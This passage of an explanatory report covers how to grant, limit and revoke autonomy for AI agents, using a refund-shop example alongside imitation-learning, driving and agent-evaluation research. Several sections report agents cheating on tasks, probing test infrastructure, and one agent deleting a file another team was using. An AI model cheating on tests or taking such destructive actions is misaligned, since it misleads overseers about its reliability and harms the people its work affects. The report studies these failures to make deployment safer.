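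Shajari tested the idea with a trading agent and a simulated broker. Under familiar market conditions, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered a state that earlier tests had not covered, the software stopped live trading and cut the limit for practice orders to $1,000. It restored the original permission when conditions returned to normal. Given the same evidence, a more risk-tolerant policy let the agent place live orders of up to $5,000, so the agent's permissions depended on the policy as well as the evidence. The experiment showed that the software changed permissions as designed, but did not test gradual promotion or whether the limits prevented losses.

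The World Economic Forum's playbook focuses on who is responsible. It requires an organization to set its own promotion gates before launch, tie test results to a specific version of the agent, and record every approval. A named risk owner must approve the first grant of autonomy and each expansion. The playbook also calls for a list of consequential actions, stating for each whether it is reversible, who must approve it, and where doubtful cases go.

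| Framework | Main evidence for promotion | Numerical thresholds | Test against later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Correction rate, quality score and human authorization | Only the three-window comparison | None reported |
| AWS | Combined score over 50 actions, plus a safety floor | Yes, except for the safety floor | None reported |
| Shajari | Evidence that applies to current conditions | Only limits for the trading example | None reported |
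| World Economic Forum | Test results, live performance and named approvals | Left to the organization | None reported |

AWS offers its numbers as a starting template. None of the four publications shows that agents promoted under its rules later caused fewer incidents. A useful test would compare action classes that barely passed a gate with similar ones that barely failed, and follow both long enough to see the results.

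### A complete gate for the refund agent

The shop can combine the useful parts of these frameworks in one written rule that starts by giving each action class its own permission. The numbers below are illustrative, and the shop would need to adjust them to its own losses and results.

| Action class | Permission | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | Agent acts alone | Only the order named in the request |
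| Refunding a lost parcel, up to $50 | Propose-only, awaiting a bounded grant | After promotion, 100 refunds a day and one per order |
| Refunding damaged goods, up to $200 | Propose-only | Staff approve every refund |
| Refunding faulty goods, over $200 | Shadow mode | Staff decide every request |
| Refusing a refund | Shadow mode | Staff make every refusal |

If the agent thinks it should refuse a lost-parcel claim, it must send the request to staff. The shop will let it pay lost-parcel refunds alone only if it meets all these conditions:

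1. The shadow run included at least 5,000 lost-parcel requests, with at least 300 from each courier and in each language that the grant will cover.
2. The agent made no forbidden attempts in 200 hostile tests, and no more than one per 1,000 ordinary requests.
3. It made the same correct decision on at least 198 of 200 test requests when the shop repeated each one four times and reworded it.
4. Reviewers found no serious errors, such as false claims or duplicate refunds, in 6,000 separate proposals.
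5. Smaller mistakes in the amount would have cost no more than $60 a month, after correcting for the ones that reviewers missed.
6. The agent referred at least 190 of 200 deliberately doubtful requests to staff, and no more than 15% of ordinary ones.
7. In a drill, staff stopped the agent and cancelled its waiting payments within five minutes.

The fourth condition depends on reviewers catching at least half of serious errors. If they caught 60 of 100 seeded errors, their true sensitivity could be as low as about 50%, and the shop should use that figure. At 50% sensitivity, it takes 6,000 clean proposals, rather than 3,000 fully checked ones, to support an error rate below 0.1%. An error rate below that limit keeps the average loss from serious errors within the $150 monthly budget. The shop needs to seed false claims and duplicate refunds separately, and it needs more proposals if reviewers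 catch fewer than half of either type.

The refunds manager signs to confirm that the evidence is complete, and the finance director signs to accept the possible loss. The agent's developers provide evidence but cannot approve its promotion. The grant expires after 90 days, and the agent returns to propose-only operation unless both people review its recent results and sign again.

To raise the limit to 200 refunds a day without increasing the $150 budget, the shop needs evidence that the serious error rate is below 0.05%. That requires about 6,000 clean refunds, each at least 60 days old and checked closely enough that the shop would probably have found any serious error. At 100 refunds a day, this takes 120 days, 60 to issue the refunds and 60 more for the last ones to age, so the shop must renew the first grant before widening it. Staff must also stop the agent within one day in every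 detection drill, which keeps the maximum loss at $10,000. The finance director must review how much money the shop has recovered from mistaken refunds.

### The demotion rule

The software should end the bounded grant and return the agent to propose-only operation as soon as the agent pays the same order twice, makes a payment outside its action class or gets around a limit. It should do the same if monitoring stops working or staff miss a scheduled audit, because the shop then has no current evidence that the agent is performing well.

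Other errors need a threshold, because even a good agent will make some. The shop could demote the agent after six confirmed serious errors in 30 days. With 3,000 refunds a month, this rule would demote an agent with a 0.1% error rate in about 8% of months. If the error rate rose to 0.2%, the rule would demote the agent in about 55% of months, and at 0.5% it would do so in more than 99%. These figures assume that the shop finds every error within the month. If it finds only half, it should lower the threshold to about four.

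Demotion must also cover payments that the agent has approved but the system has not yet made. Shajari's software gives each set of permissions a version number and rejects any order approved under an old version. In a test, it blocked an outdated order before the order reached the simulated broker. The refund shop could use the same method to cancel pending refunds, as long as the payment system checks the version number when it pays.

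Automatic demotion gives outsiders a way to disrupt the service. Shajari warns that attackers could produce misleading evidence to make software withdraw an agent's permissions. AWS demotes an agent when it detects an attempt to inject instructions. Detection relies partly on known phrases, so a customer might trigger a demotion just by typing one. The shop should block and investigate the request, but demote the agent only if the agent tried to follow the instruction or the shop can no longer trust its safeguards.

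Any member of staff can pause the agent, but only the refunds manager and the finance director together can restore its permission. Before they do, the shop must find and correct the cause, then put the agent through the full gate again with new cases. If the cause could affect other action classes, as a fault in how the agent reads order records could, the shop should pause those classes too.

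## Why can an agent that did well in shadow mode fail once it acts?

In shadow mode, staff make the real decision at every step, so an agent never faces the results of its own mistakes. Once the agent acts, a mistake can carry over into later steps, and customers respond to what the agent does. Either effect can raise its error rate well above the rate recorded in shadow mode.

### Shifts that the agent causes

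A distribution shift is a difference between the cases an operator tested an agent on and the cases the agent meets later. Some shifts have outside causes, such as a new courier or an updated model, and others come from the agent itself.

Suppose a customer complains about a faulty coat. The staff ask for a photograph, while the agent would have asked for an order number that was already on file. The log records one disagreement. The customer then sends the photograph, and the agent judges it well. If the agent had been in charge, it would have received an irritated reply and no photograph, a situation that never occurs in the shadow run.

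Engineers call a test open-loop if the agent's decisions do not affect what it sees next, and closed-loop if they do. Shadow mode is open-loop. This matters little for a task with one decision, such as refunding a lost parcel, but more for a dispute that takes many steps.

### Success over 20 steps

Suppose a dispute takes 20 steps and the agent agrees with the staff on 99% of them. If every disagreement is a mistake that ruins the dispute's outcome, and mistakes are independent, the agent handles 0.99^20, or about 82%, of disputes correctly. To handle 99% correctly, it would need to be right on about 99.95% of steps.

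Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula and warn that its assumptions are simplifications. Real agents sometimes correct themselves. If the agent repaired four out of five mistakes before they did any damage, it would complete about 96% of cases. A shadow run can't show how often the agent would repair its mistakes, because each case continues from the staff's correct step and the agent never has to deal with its own wrong one.

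One mistake can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate a model's later updates became, even though the researchers scored each update separately from the total before it.

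Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect, so it may be weaker in current agents. But reasoning does not undo a mistake's consequences outside the conversation, such as a refund paid to the wrong person.

### The quadratic bound

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved how bad the problem can get for an imitator, a system that learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as:

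J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T² × ε

- J is the expected total cost of a task, where each step costs between 0 and 1.
- T is the number of steps.
- ε is the imitator's average error rate in the situations that the expert's decisions produce.

If the staff are the expert, ε is the rate at which the agent disagrees with them at each step of a shadow run. With 20 steps and 1% disagreement, the agent could do worse than the staff by up to 20² × 0.01 = 4, the equivalent of four completely failed steps. If one mistake never led to another, the agent would fail only 0.2 steps on average. Doubling the task to 40 steps doubles that average to 0.4 but quadruples the upper limit to 16.

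*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why failures can grow with the square of a task's length, using a hypothetical imitator that fails every step after its first mistake. A longer task gives it more chances to make that mistake and more steps to fail afterwards. If it has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, it fails an average of 2.0 steps in a 20-step task and 7.2 in a 40-step task.

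The bound describes the worst case. Ross and colleagues note that errors grow quadratically in some tasks but more slowly in many others. Most language-model agents are also trained on more than imitation, which may help them recover from mistakes. Even so, an agent that rarely disagreed with staff on their cases can still make many errors on the cases that its own actions lead to.

### Learning from the agent's own situations

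Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It has four steps:

1. Train the learner on the expert's recorded decisions.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier records, retrain the learner on everything, and repeat.

The learner thus gets training in how to recover from its own mistakes. If its error rate in the situations it reaches itself is ε, its extra cost over T steps is at most u × T × ε, where u is the most one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When u is 2, the limit for the 20-step task is 0.4 instead of 4.

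This works only if mistakes are recoverable. An unnecessary question might mean one more message for the shop, but if one mistake can ruin all 20 steps, u is 20 and the limit is 4 again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, a learner that can ask an expert questions can do no better than with plain imitation.

Researchers have recently applied the idea to language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that agents drifted further from the situations the expert had encountered as a task went on. In its remedy, the agent begins a task and an expert model finishes it, which produces examples of recovery. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) alternates between a small model and its teacher from turn to turn, and reports consistent gains on programming tasks not used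 in training.

### Two driving experiments

Research on self-driving cars provides some of the clearest measurements of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a simulated car using camera images. They measured how much each model's steering differed from an expert's on recorded drives, then let the model steer through 25 trips.

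The researchers compared steering error with completed trips in an unfamiliar town, using the half of the models with the lowest steering error. The correlation had a strength of only 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of two models with similar steering errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

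The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers added images to the recorded data from cameras pointing left and right, which showed views away from the expert's path. The refund shop could similarly test its agent on half-finished disputes in which a member of staff had already asked the wrong question.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems in opposite orders. They used 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator based on real driving records. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's intended path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. In the closed-loop tests, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds and earns points for progress, safety and comfort. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to the planner's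 car.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, which learned from human drivers | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM, a simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 options and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned forecast to PDM-Closed | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

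In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open chose the same lane as the human, but its small errors accumulated until it drifted off the road.

The planner PDM-Hybrid shows that an open-loop score can be a poor measure of driving. The simulated car follows only the first two seconds of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues used a learned forecast to change only the part after that. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left the closed-loop scores unchanged.

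The closed-loop tests have weaknesses too. IDM also controls the reacting traffic, which may give it an unfair advantage, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that presents the nuPlan benchmark. But IDM scored almost as well with recorded traffic. The simulator also gave every planner perfect information about nearby cars, which a real vehicle would not have.

### Replayed, simulated and live results for language-model agents

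Developers of agents that operate phones and websites often replay recorded tasks and check whether the agent chooses the recorded action at each step. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how this can mislead. An agent chooses the recorded action 20% of the time and an equally valid alternative 70% of the time, so it succeeds on 90% of attempts but scores 20%. After more training, it chooses the recorded action 40% of the time and the alternative only 10%, so its score doubles to 40% while its success rate falls to 50%.

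Agents can also do better live than in replay. *UItron* (2025) reports that its agents consistently did better on live Chinese phone apps than in replay, and suggests that this was because they could explore and recover from errors. A replay score can therefore overstate or understate live performance, depending on how much freedom a task allows.

A partial solution is to include the agent's own reasoning and actions in the history it sees. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) does this after every step that matches the recording. *UI-S1* (2025) reports that a "semi-online" score of this kind accounted for 93% of the variation in interactive results, while two standard replay scores correlated only weakly with those results. But the method in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning* returns to the recorded history after a mismatch,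 so it still doesn't test recovery.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared how four models did when they wrote a complete plan in advance and when they chose actions one at a time as the environment responded. All four did worse when acting. The best, GPT-4o, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks by planning but only 40% by acting. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted at all, it never checked the state of its environment. These are older models, but the result suggests that acting requires habits, such as checking, that a planning test doesn't measure.

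The closest published parallel to the refund shop is Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta replaced GPT-5.4, which handled refunds and complaints, with a smaller model of its own. The first version learned from records of the existing agent's work. It passed 93% of 559 simulated cases, up from 79% before that training. With real customers, however, its satisfaction rate was 4.6 percentage points below that of GPT-5.4, which was serving other customers at the same time.

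The team then applied the DAgger principle. In each of five rounds, the new model served customers, and an outside AI system looked for its failures. For each failure that was the model's fault, the system found the first wrong decision and proposed a better one. The team used these corrections to train the model on its own responses at those points. After the fifth round, satisfaction was 1.7 points higher than with GPT-5.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

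The simulated pass rate was a poor guide to this improvement. The version with the highest pass rate (95.3%) trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.1 points in customer satisfaction, while the final version matched it despite passing only 94.1% of simulated cases. An operator who relied on the pass rate would have chosen the version that satisfied customers less. The comparison is rough because customer ratings were sparse and satisfaction doesn't show that a refund was correct.

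### How people respond to the agent's decisions

An agent can also change the cases it receives by changing how people behave. Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it described. Such predictions can be self-defeating, as when an app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers fill it, or self-fulfilling, as when an agent treats a customer as a likely troublemaker and provokes a complaint.

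*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the effect as a distribution shift in response to deployment and treats deliberate attacks on a model as a special case. In a shadow run, the shop measures the agent's average loss on requests that arrive while staff decide, but it needs to know the average loss on requests that arrive while the agent decides, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls "performative risk".

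Shadow mode can't show whether customers will learn to fool the agent, because they never see its decisions. Suppose the live agent accepts 5% of false stories and always gives the same answer to the same story. A fraudster who tries 20 different stories has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it and share it with others. The agent would still reject 95% of new false stories, but a growing share of the false claims it receives would reuse stories that had already worked.

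Suppose the shop receives three false claims a month that the agent would pay, at $45 each. The expected loss is $135, within the shop's budget of $150. If the story that gets these claims paid spreads and their number rises to 300 a month, the loss becomes $13,500, even though the agent judges claims exactly as before. Honest customers adapt too, and may learn to include a tracking number, which helps the agent, or to exaggerate the damage, which doesn't. Traders face a related problem called market impact, in which their own orders move prices.

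Retraining on new data may restore an agent's accuracy, but an accurate agent can still act badly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible in principle, however much the predictions influence events, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses certain customers' refunds could accurately predict that they will never shop at the store again, because its refusals drive them away.

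### Sandboxes with working state

A sandbox is a test environment in which actions have consequences but can't affect real customers or money. To test how an agent handles the results of its own actions, each action must change the records the agent sees later. A simulated payment system that always replies "payment accepted" without changing any records can't test this.

Keeta's simulator, for example, records a refund only if the agent issues one, whatever the agent tells the customer, and repeating a request does not issue a second refund. A simulated clock triggers later events, such as the end of a refund review. The agent can learn an order's status only by looking it up, and the simulated customer is given only the information a real one would have seen. At the end, the software checks both the final records and the steps the agent took.

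A sandbox like this makes the agent deal with its own mistakes without risk to customers. But it can reproduce only the behaviour its designers know about. A simulator that blocks duplicate refunds won't reveal that the real payment system allows them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured how closely their simulator matches live service.

### Simulated users

A sandbox for a customer-service agent also needs customers, and a language model can play them. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and live results for four versions of a card-delivery agent at Nubank, a digital bank. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, which is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four unrelated pairs of scores would show a correlation at least that strong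 about a quarter of the time.

Nubank then used simulation to choose candidates for live trials. One new agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points, and a later model change raised it by another 8.8. These results suggest simulation can find good candidates. They don't show how many good ones failed it, because only candidates that passed were eligible for live trials. The simulation also didn't test the bank's real systems, because its tools were simulated.

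Simulated customers are often too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% of the time with the models. The models tended to volunteer complete information and remain polite. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49% of its messages and wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 15% and 29% for people.

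The error varies, so an operator can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with simulated customers and with American participants. On tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it completed 31% of attempts with people. On tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation, it completed only 39% with people. Some of this difference may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. They also found that changing the model that played the customer could move the agent's success rate by nearly nine points.

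The agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English (39.4% versus 50.6%), and the simulation matched the first group's results less closely. An average over simulated customers could hide that difference. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. But even paid participants have less reason than a real fraudster to search for weaknesses.

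### Small randomized live trials

In a randomized trial, the agent handles real customers on real systems while staff handle others over the same period, which makes the comparison fair. The refund shop should randomly assign each customer, rather than each step or request, to the agent or to staff. If staff took over after each decision, the agent wouldn't have to deal with the results of its mistakes, just as in shadow mode. If the software assigned each request separately, a customer whom staff refused could try again and reach the agent.

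Small trials are slow to detect modest harm. Suppose 2% of the staff's cases lead to a valid complaint, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% under the agent. If the agent handles 5% of all requests, or 500 a month, the trial needs about 2,400 of the agent's cases, which takes nearly five months. It could reveal a disastrous agent much sooner.

A small trial also understates how people will respond to a full launch. A fraudster with one account has only a 5% chance of being assigned to the agent, so fraudsters have little reason to share tricks that work on it. The trial is therefore better at measuring how the agent affects today's customers than how customers will behave once it handles most requests.

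### Short bounded grants

A bounded grant exposes the agent to nearly all the requests in one action class. This gives people a chance to learn how the agent behaves while the grant's limits cap the loss. The evidence applies only within those limits, because larger payments would attract more fraud.

A one-week grant of autonomy limits losses but may end before fraudsters have found a weakness, and long before banks report disputed payments. A series of short grants, with a review between them, gives people time to respond without committing the shop to a long one.

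The shop should also keep sending a random 10% of eligible requests to staff, so it can see what kinds of claims are arriving. If it only compared results before and after the launch, it might blame the agent for a rise in fraud that would have happened anyway, or miss false claims that the agent had paid. If staff find no false claims among 300 requests in the first month but nine in the third, customers' behaviour has probably changed, whatever the cause. The shop should then return these refunds to propose-only mode while it finds out which stories the agent has been accepting.

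## Which changes make a track record out of date?

A track record describes one version of an agent, with particular instructions, tools and permissions, handling a particular mix of requests. It becomes weaker evidence when any of these changes. Apart from shifts the agent itself causes, four kinds of change matter: new kinds of input, a new model version, new prompts or tools, and greater volume or wider permissions. Each needs its own check, and a new model usually weakens the record most.

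### New kinds of input

An agent's failure rate can rise even if the agent stays exactly the same. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, write a system's overall failure rate as a weighted average:

failure rate = Σᵢ tᵢ × qᵢ

- tᵢ is the share of requests that are of type i.
- qᵢ is the failure rate on that type.

Suppose the refund shop uses three couriers, and the agent finds courier C's records the hardest to interpret.

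| Courier | Agent's failure rate | Share of requests during testing | Share this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 0.05% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0.40% | 10% | 30% |

The overall failure rate was 0.067% during testing and is now 0.143%. With 3,000 refunds a month of up to $50 each, the average monthly loss could rise from about $100 to $215, which is over the shop's $150 budget.

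The shop won't know the failure rates this precisely, but it can watch the shares. A common drift statistic, the population stability index, compares them:

PSI = Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ln(bᵢ ÷ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of type i during testing and bᵢ is its share now. Courier A contributes (0.4 − 0.6) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6), or 0.08. Courier B contributes nothing, and courier C contributes (0.3 − 0.1) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1), or 0.22. The total is 0.30. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The shop's total is above 0.25, so it should investigate.

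The index measures the size of a change but not whether it does harm. If the shares had moved the other way, from this month's mix to the test mix, the index would also be 0.30, although the failure rate would have halved. The formula also can't be used if a type was absent during testing, because it would divide by zero. The software should send staff any request involving a new courier.

The shop can prepare for some shifts by testing the agent on a harder mix of tasks than it expects in live service. Salako and colleagues show that the live failure rate should then be no higher than the test rate, as long as the failure rate for each type of task stays the same.

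### Changes in the right answer

That last condition can fail without affecting the drift index. Suppose courier B starts compensating some customers directly for lost parcels. Their requests to the shop look the same as before, but the right answer has changed from paying to refusing. Statisticians call this concept drift. The index stays at zero because the couriers' shares haven't changed. If the new policy affects a third of courier B's requests, the agent will wrongly pay about 300 refunds a month, costing up to $15,000.

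The shop has to check the agent's answers as well as its inputs to detect concept drift. If 10% of refunds are now wrong, a random audit of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are wrong, the shop needs to audit about 300 to have a 95% chance. The auditors also need information the agent lacked, such as the courier's own payment records, or they may make the same mistake.

Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of falling quality scores and recommend a different response to each. If the human expert's method has changed, the agent needs new examples to learn from. If the agent has become worse, the operator should restore an earlier version and review its work more often. If the standard for judging outputs has changed, the operator should revise the scoring criteria and recalculate old scores, so that old and new scores are comparable.

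### New prompts and tools

The shop writes its own prompts and chooses its own tools, so the version numbers in the agent's log show when these change. The effects of a change are harder to predict. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure.

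A sentence added to the refund agent's prompt to stop false claims could also make it refuse honest customers. The shop should therefore rerun its tests after every prompt change, including tests on requests the change wasn't meant to affect.

### Greater volume and wider permissions

Raising the daily limit from 100 refunds to 300 triples the expected number of errors, even if the failure rate stays the same. The rate may also rise if the extra requests are harder than the ones the agent already handles, or if more simultaneous payments expose timing faults.

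Widening a permission changes the agent's situation even if the model, prompt and requests stay the same. Under a $50 limit, the payment system would block the agent from refunding $90 for a $40 parcel. If the shop raises the limit to $100, the agent can make that mistake on requests it has handled safely for months. The agent's record was clean partly because the old limit ruled out larger refunds, and the record contains no live decisions on refunds between $50 and $100.

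The operator doesn't need statistics to detect a deliberate expansion of the agent's permissions, because somebody has to authorise it. Permissions can also expand by accident, for example when an engineer adds a function to an existing tool. To catch this, the operator can compare the agent's actual permissions with the written grant every day and suspend any that don't match.

### Regressions between model versions

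A new model version can be better on average and still fail cases that the old one handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such case a negative flip. They studied updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On one programming test, the older model solved 43 to 125 of the usable problems, depending on the update, and the newer model failed 10 to 17 of those.

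Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's output. No single sign worked best for every task and update. Most of the signs they tried require access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell models as an online service usually don't provide.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied a judgement task closer to the refund agent's work. Models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these grades with those of human assessors. They changed only the model and kept the same two prompts. One prompt asked directly for a grade, and the other had the model work through a set of questions.

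| Update | Prompt | Matches with human grades, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct grade | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Set of questions | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | Direct grade | 46.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | Set of questions | 47.9% | 15.2% |

The same GPT update made results much worse with one prompt and better with the other, so operators can't judge an update without testing it on their own prompts. Even the successful Gemini update turned some correct grades into wrong ones, at a rate of 5.7% across the two years of test data. Yu and colleagues found that newer models sometimes applied the criteria too strictly or relied on matching keywords. They conclude that operators should revalidate their prompts whenever the model changes.

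An operator can't do that without knowing that the model has changed. The shop should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and run the same few hundred test requests every day to catch changes the provider doesn't announce. Random variation probably won't hide a large change. When Yu and colleagues repeated their test three times on each Gemini Flash model, the share of matching grades had a standard deviation of less than 0.1%.

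### The Gray Swan tracker

Accuracy tests can also miss changes in how an agent gets its results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

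| Model | Maker | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so a good record with one Google model is little evidence about another. Those two models differ in generation and product line, but the rate also varied within Anthropic's Opus line. These figures are imprecise, and Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, so the maker's name might help the shop choose which models to test, but it can't replace testing them.

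In the study by Yu and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash graded passages about as well as the version before it. An operator who looked only at those grades would have had no warning of its cheating rate. Operators comparing versions should therefore also count forbidden attempts and check how each agent reached its answer.

### Carrying confidence from an old version to a new one

Some evidence stays valid after a model update because it isn't about the model. The shop still knows how many bad proposals its reviewers catch, how quickly staff can stop the agent and whether the payment system enforces its limits. It is harder to tell whether the old model's clean record supports trust in the new one's decisions.

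IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. They use conservative Bayesian inference to combine the old system's record with an assessor's confidence, φ, that the new system is no worse.

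Suppose the shop is 90% confident that each version fails on at most 0.01% of cases, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. It wants to claim that the new version fails on at most 0.1% of cases, before that version has handled any. Their formula gives these results:

| Clean cases from the old version | Minimum confidence in the new version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 92% |
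| 10,000 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 46% |

Beyond a certain point, more success by the old version reduces confidence in the new one. The shop has allowed a 5% chance that the new version is worse, but hasn't specified how that 5% is spread over the two versions' possible failure rates. In the worst case, all of it falls on the possibility that the old version never fails and the new one fails slightly more than 0.1% of the time. A version that never fails is the most likely to produce 30,000 clean cases, so a longer clean record makes this possibility more probable.

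The argument therefore fails if the shop's stated beliefs allow the new version to be bad precisely when the old one is very good. Salako and colleagues recognise that few assessors would hold such a belief, but the shop has to rule it out explicitly. One way to do so, given by Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, is to require the assessor's confidence in the improvement to stay the same however reliable the old version turns out to be. They call this condition unconditional improvement.

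Under this condition, the minimum confidence approaches φ (95% in the example) as the old version's clean record grows. The new version then needs about 1,830 clean cases of its own to reach 99% confidence, compared with about 2,660 if the shop ignores the old version's record.

The condition is easiest to justify when the change only adds a safeguard. If the shop adds a rule that blocks second refunds on the same order, the new system should make only mistakes that the old one would also have made. Some doubt remains because the rule itself could be faulty.

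Replacing the language model is different because negative flips are new mistakes. The new model may still fail less often overall, but the shop would have to base φ on how similar updates have turned out. Yu and colleagues found that the share of matching grades rose in only about two-thirds of comparisons between consecutive versions. If φ were about 67%, even an unlimited clean record from the old model could not by itself justify more than about 67% confidence in the new one. The two-thirds figure comes from a grading task, so the shop should replace it with its own results as it tests more updates.

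### Full requalification or a comparison on the same cases

Full requalification means putting the new version through the gate again. For lost parcels, the shop's gate requires 5,000 shadow requests and then 6,000 reviewed proposals, which takes nearly two months at 6,000 such requests a month. If each review takes two minutes, the reviews take 200 hours of staff time. Gray Swan's tracker lists five models from Google and OpenAI with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026, so a newer model may well appear before the shop finishes testing one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues say that repeating extensive testing for every version of a self-driving car seems unaffordable.

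The shop doesn't have to adopt every new model. The old version can keep its grant while the shop tests the new one, as long as the provider still offers the old version. The delay matters more when a provider withdraws the old version at short notice.

A quicker option is to have both versions decide the same stored requests, using only cases old enough for mistakes to have been discovered. Running 6,000 requests might take a few hours, and staff need to judge only the ones where the versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60, and the new version is right on 40 of them. If the two versions were equally accurate, the new one would have less than a 1% chance of doing at least this well. It could still cost the shop more, for instance if the 40 mistakes it avoids are wrong amounts and the 20 it introduces are approvals of false claims.

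A comparison can also support a limit on the new version's failure rate:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of negative flips

If the old version's record supports an upper limit of 0.05% on its failure rate, and the new version has no negative flips in 6,000 cases, the new version's failure rate should be below 0.1%. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has only 90%. To raise that to 95%, the shop would need about 7,400 clean cases for each limit. The calculation assumes that the stored cases resemble current ones. The shop should also keep adding new cases so that its developers don't tune the agent to an old set.

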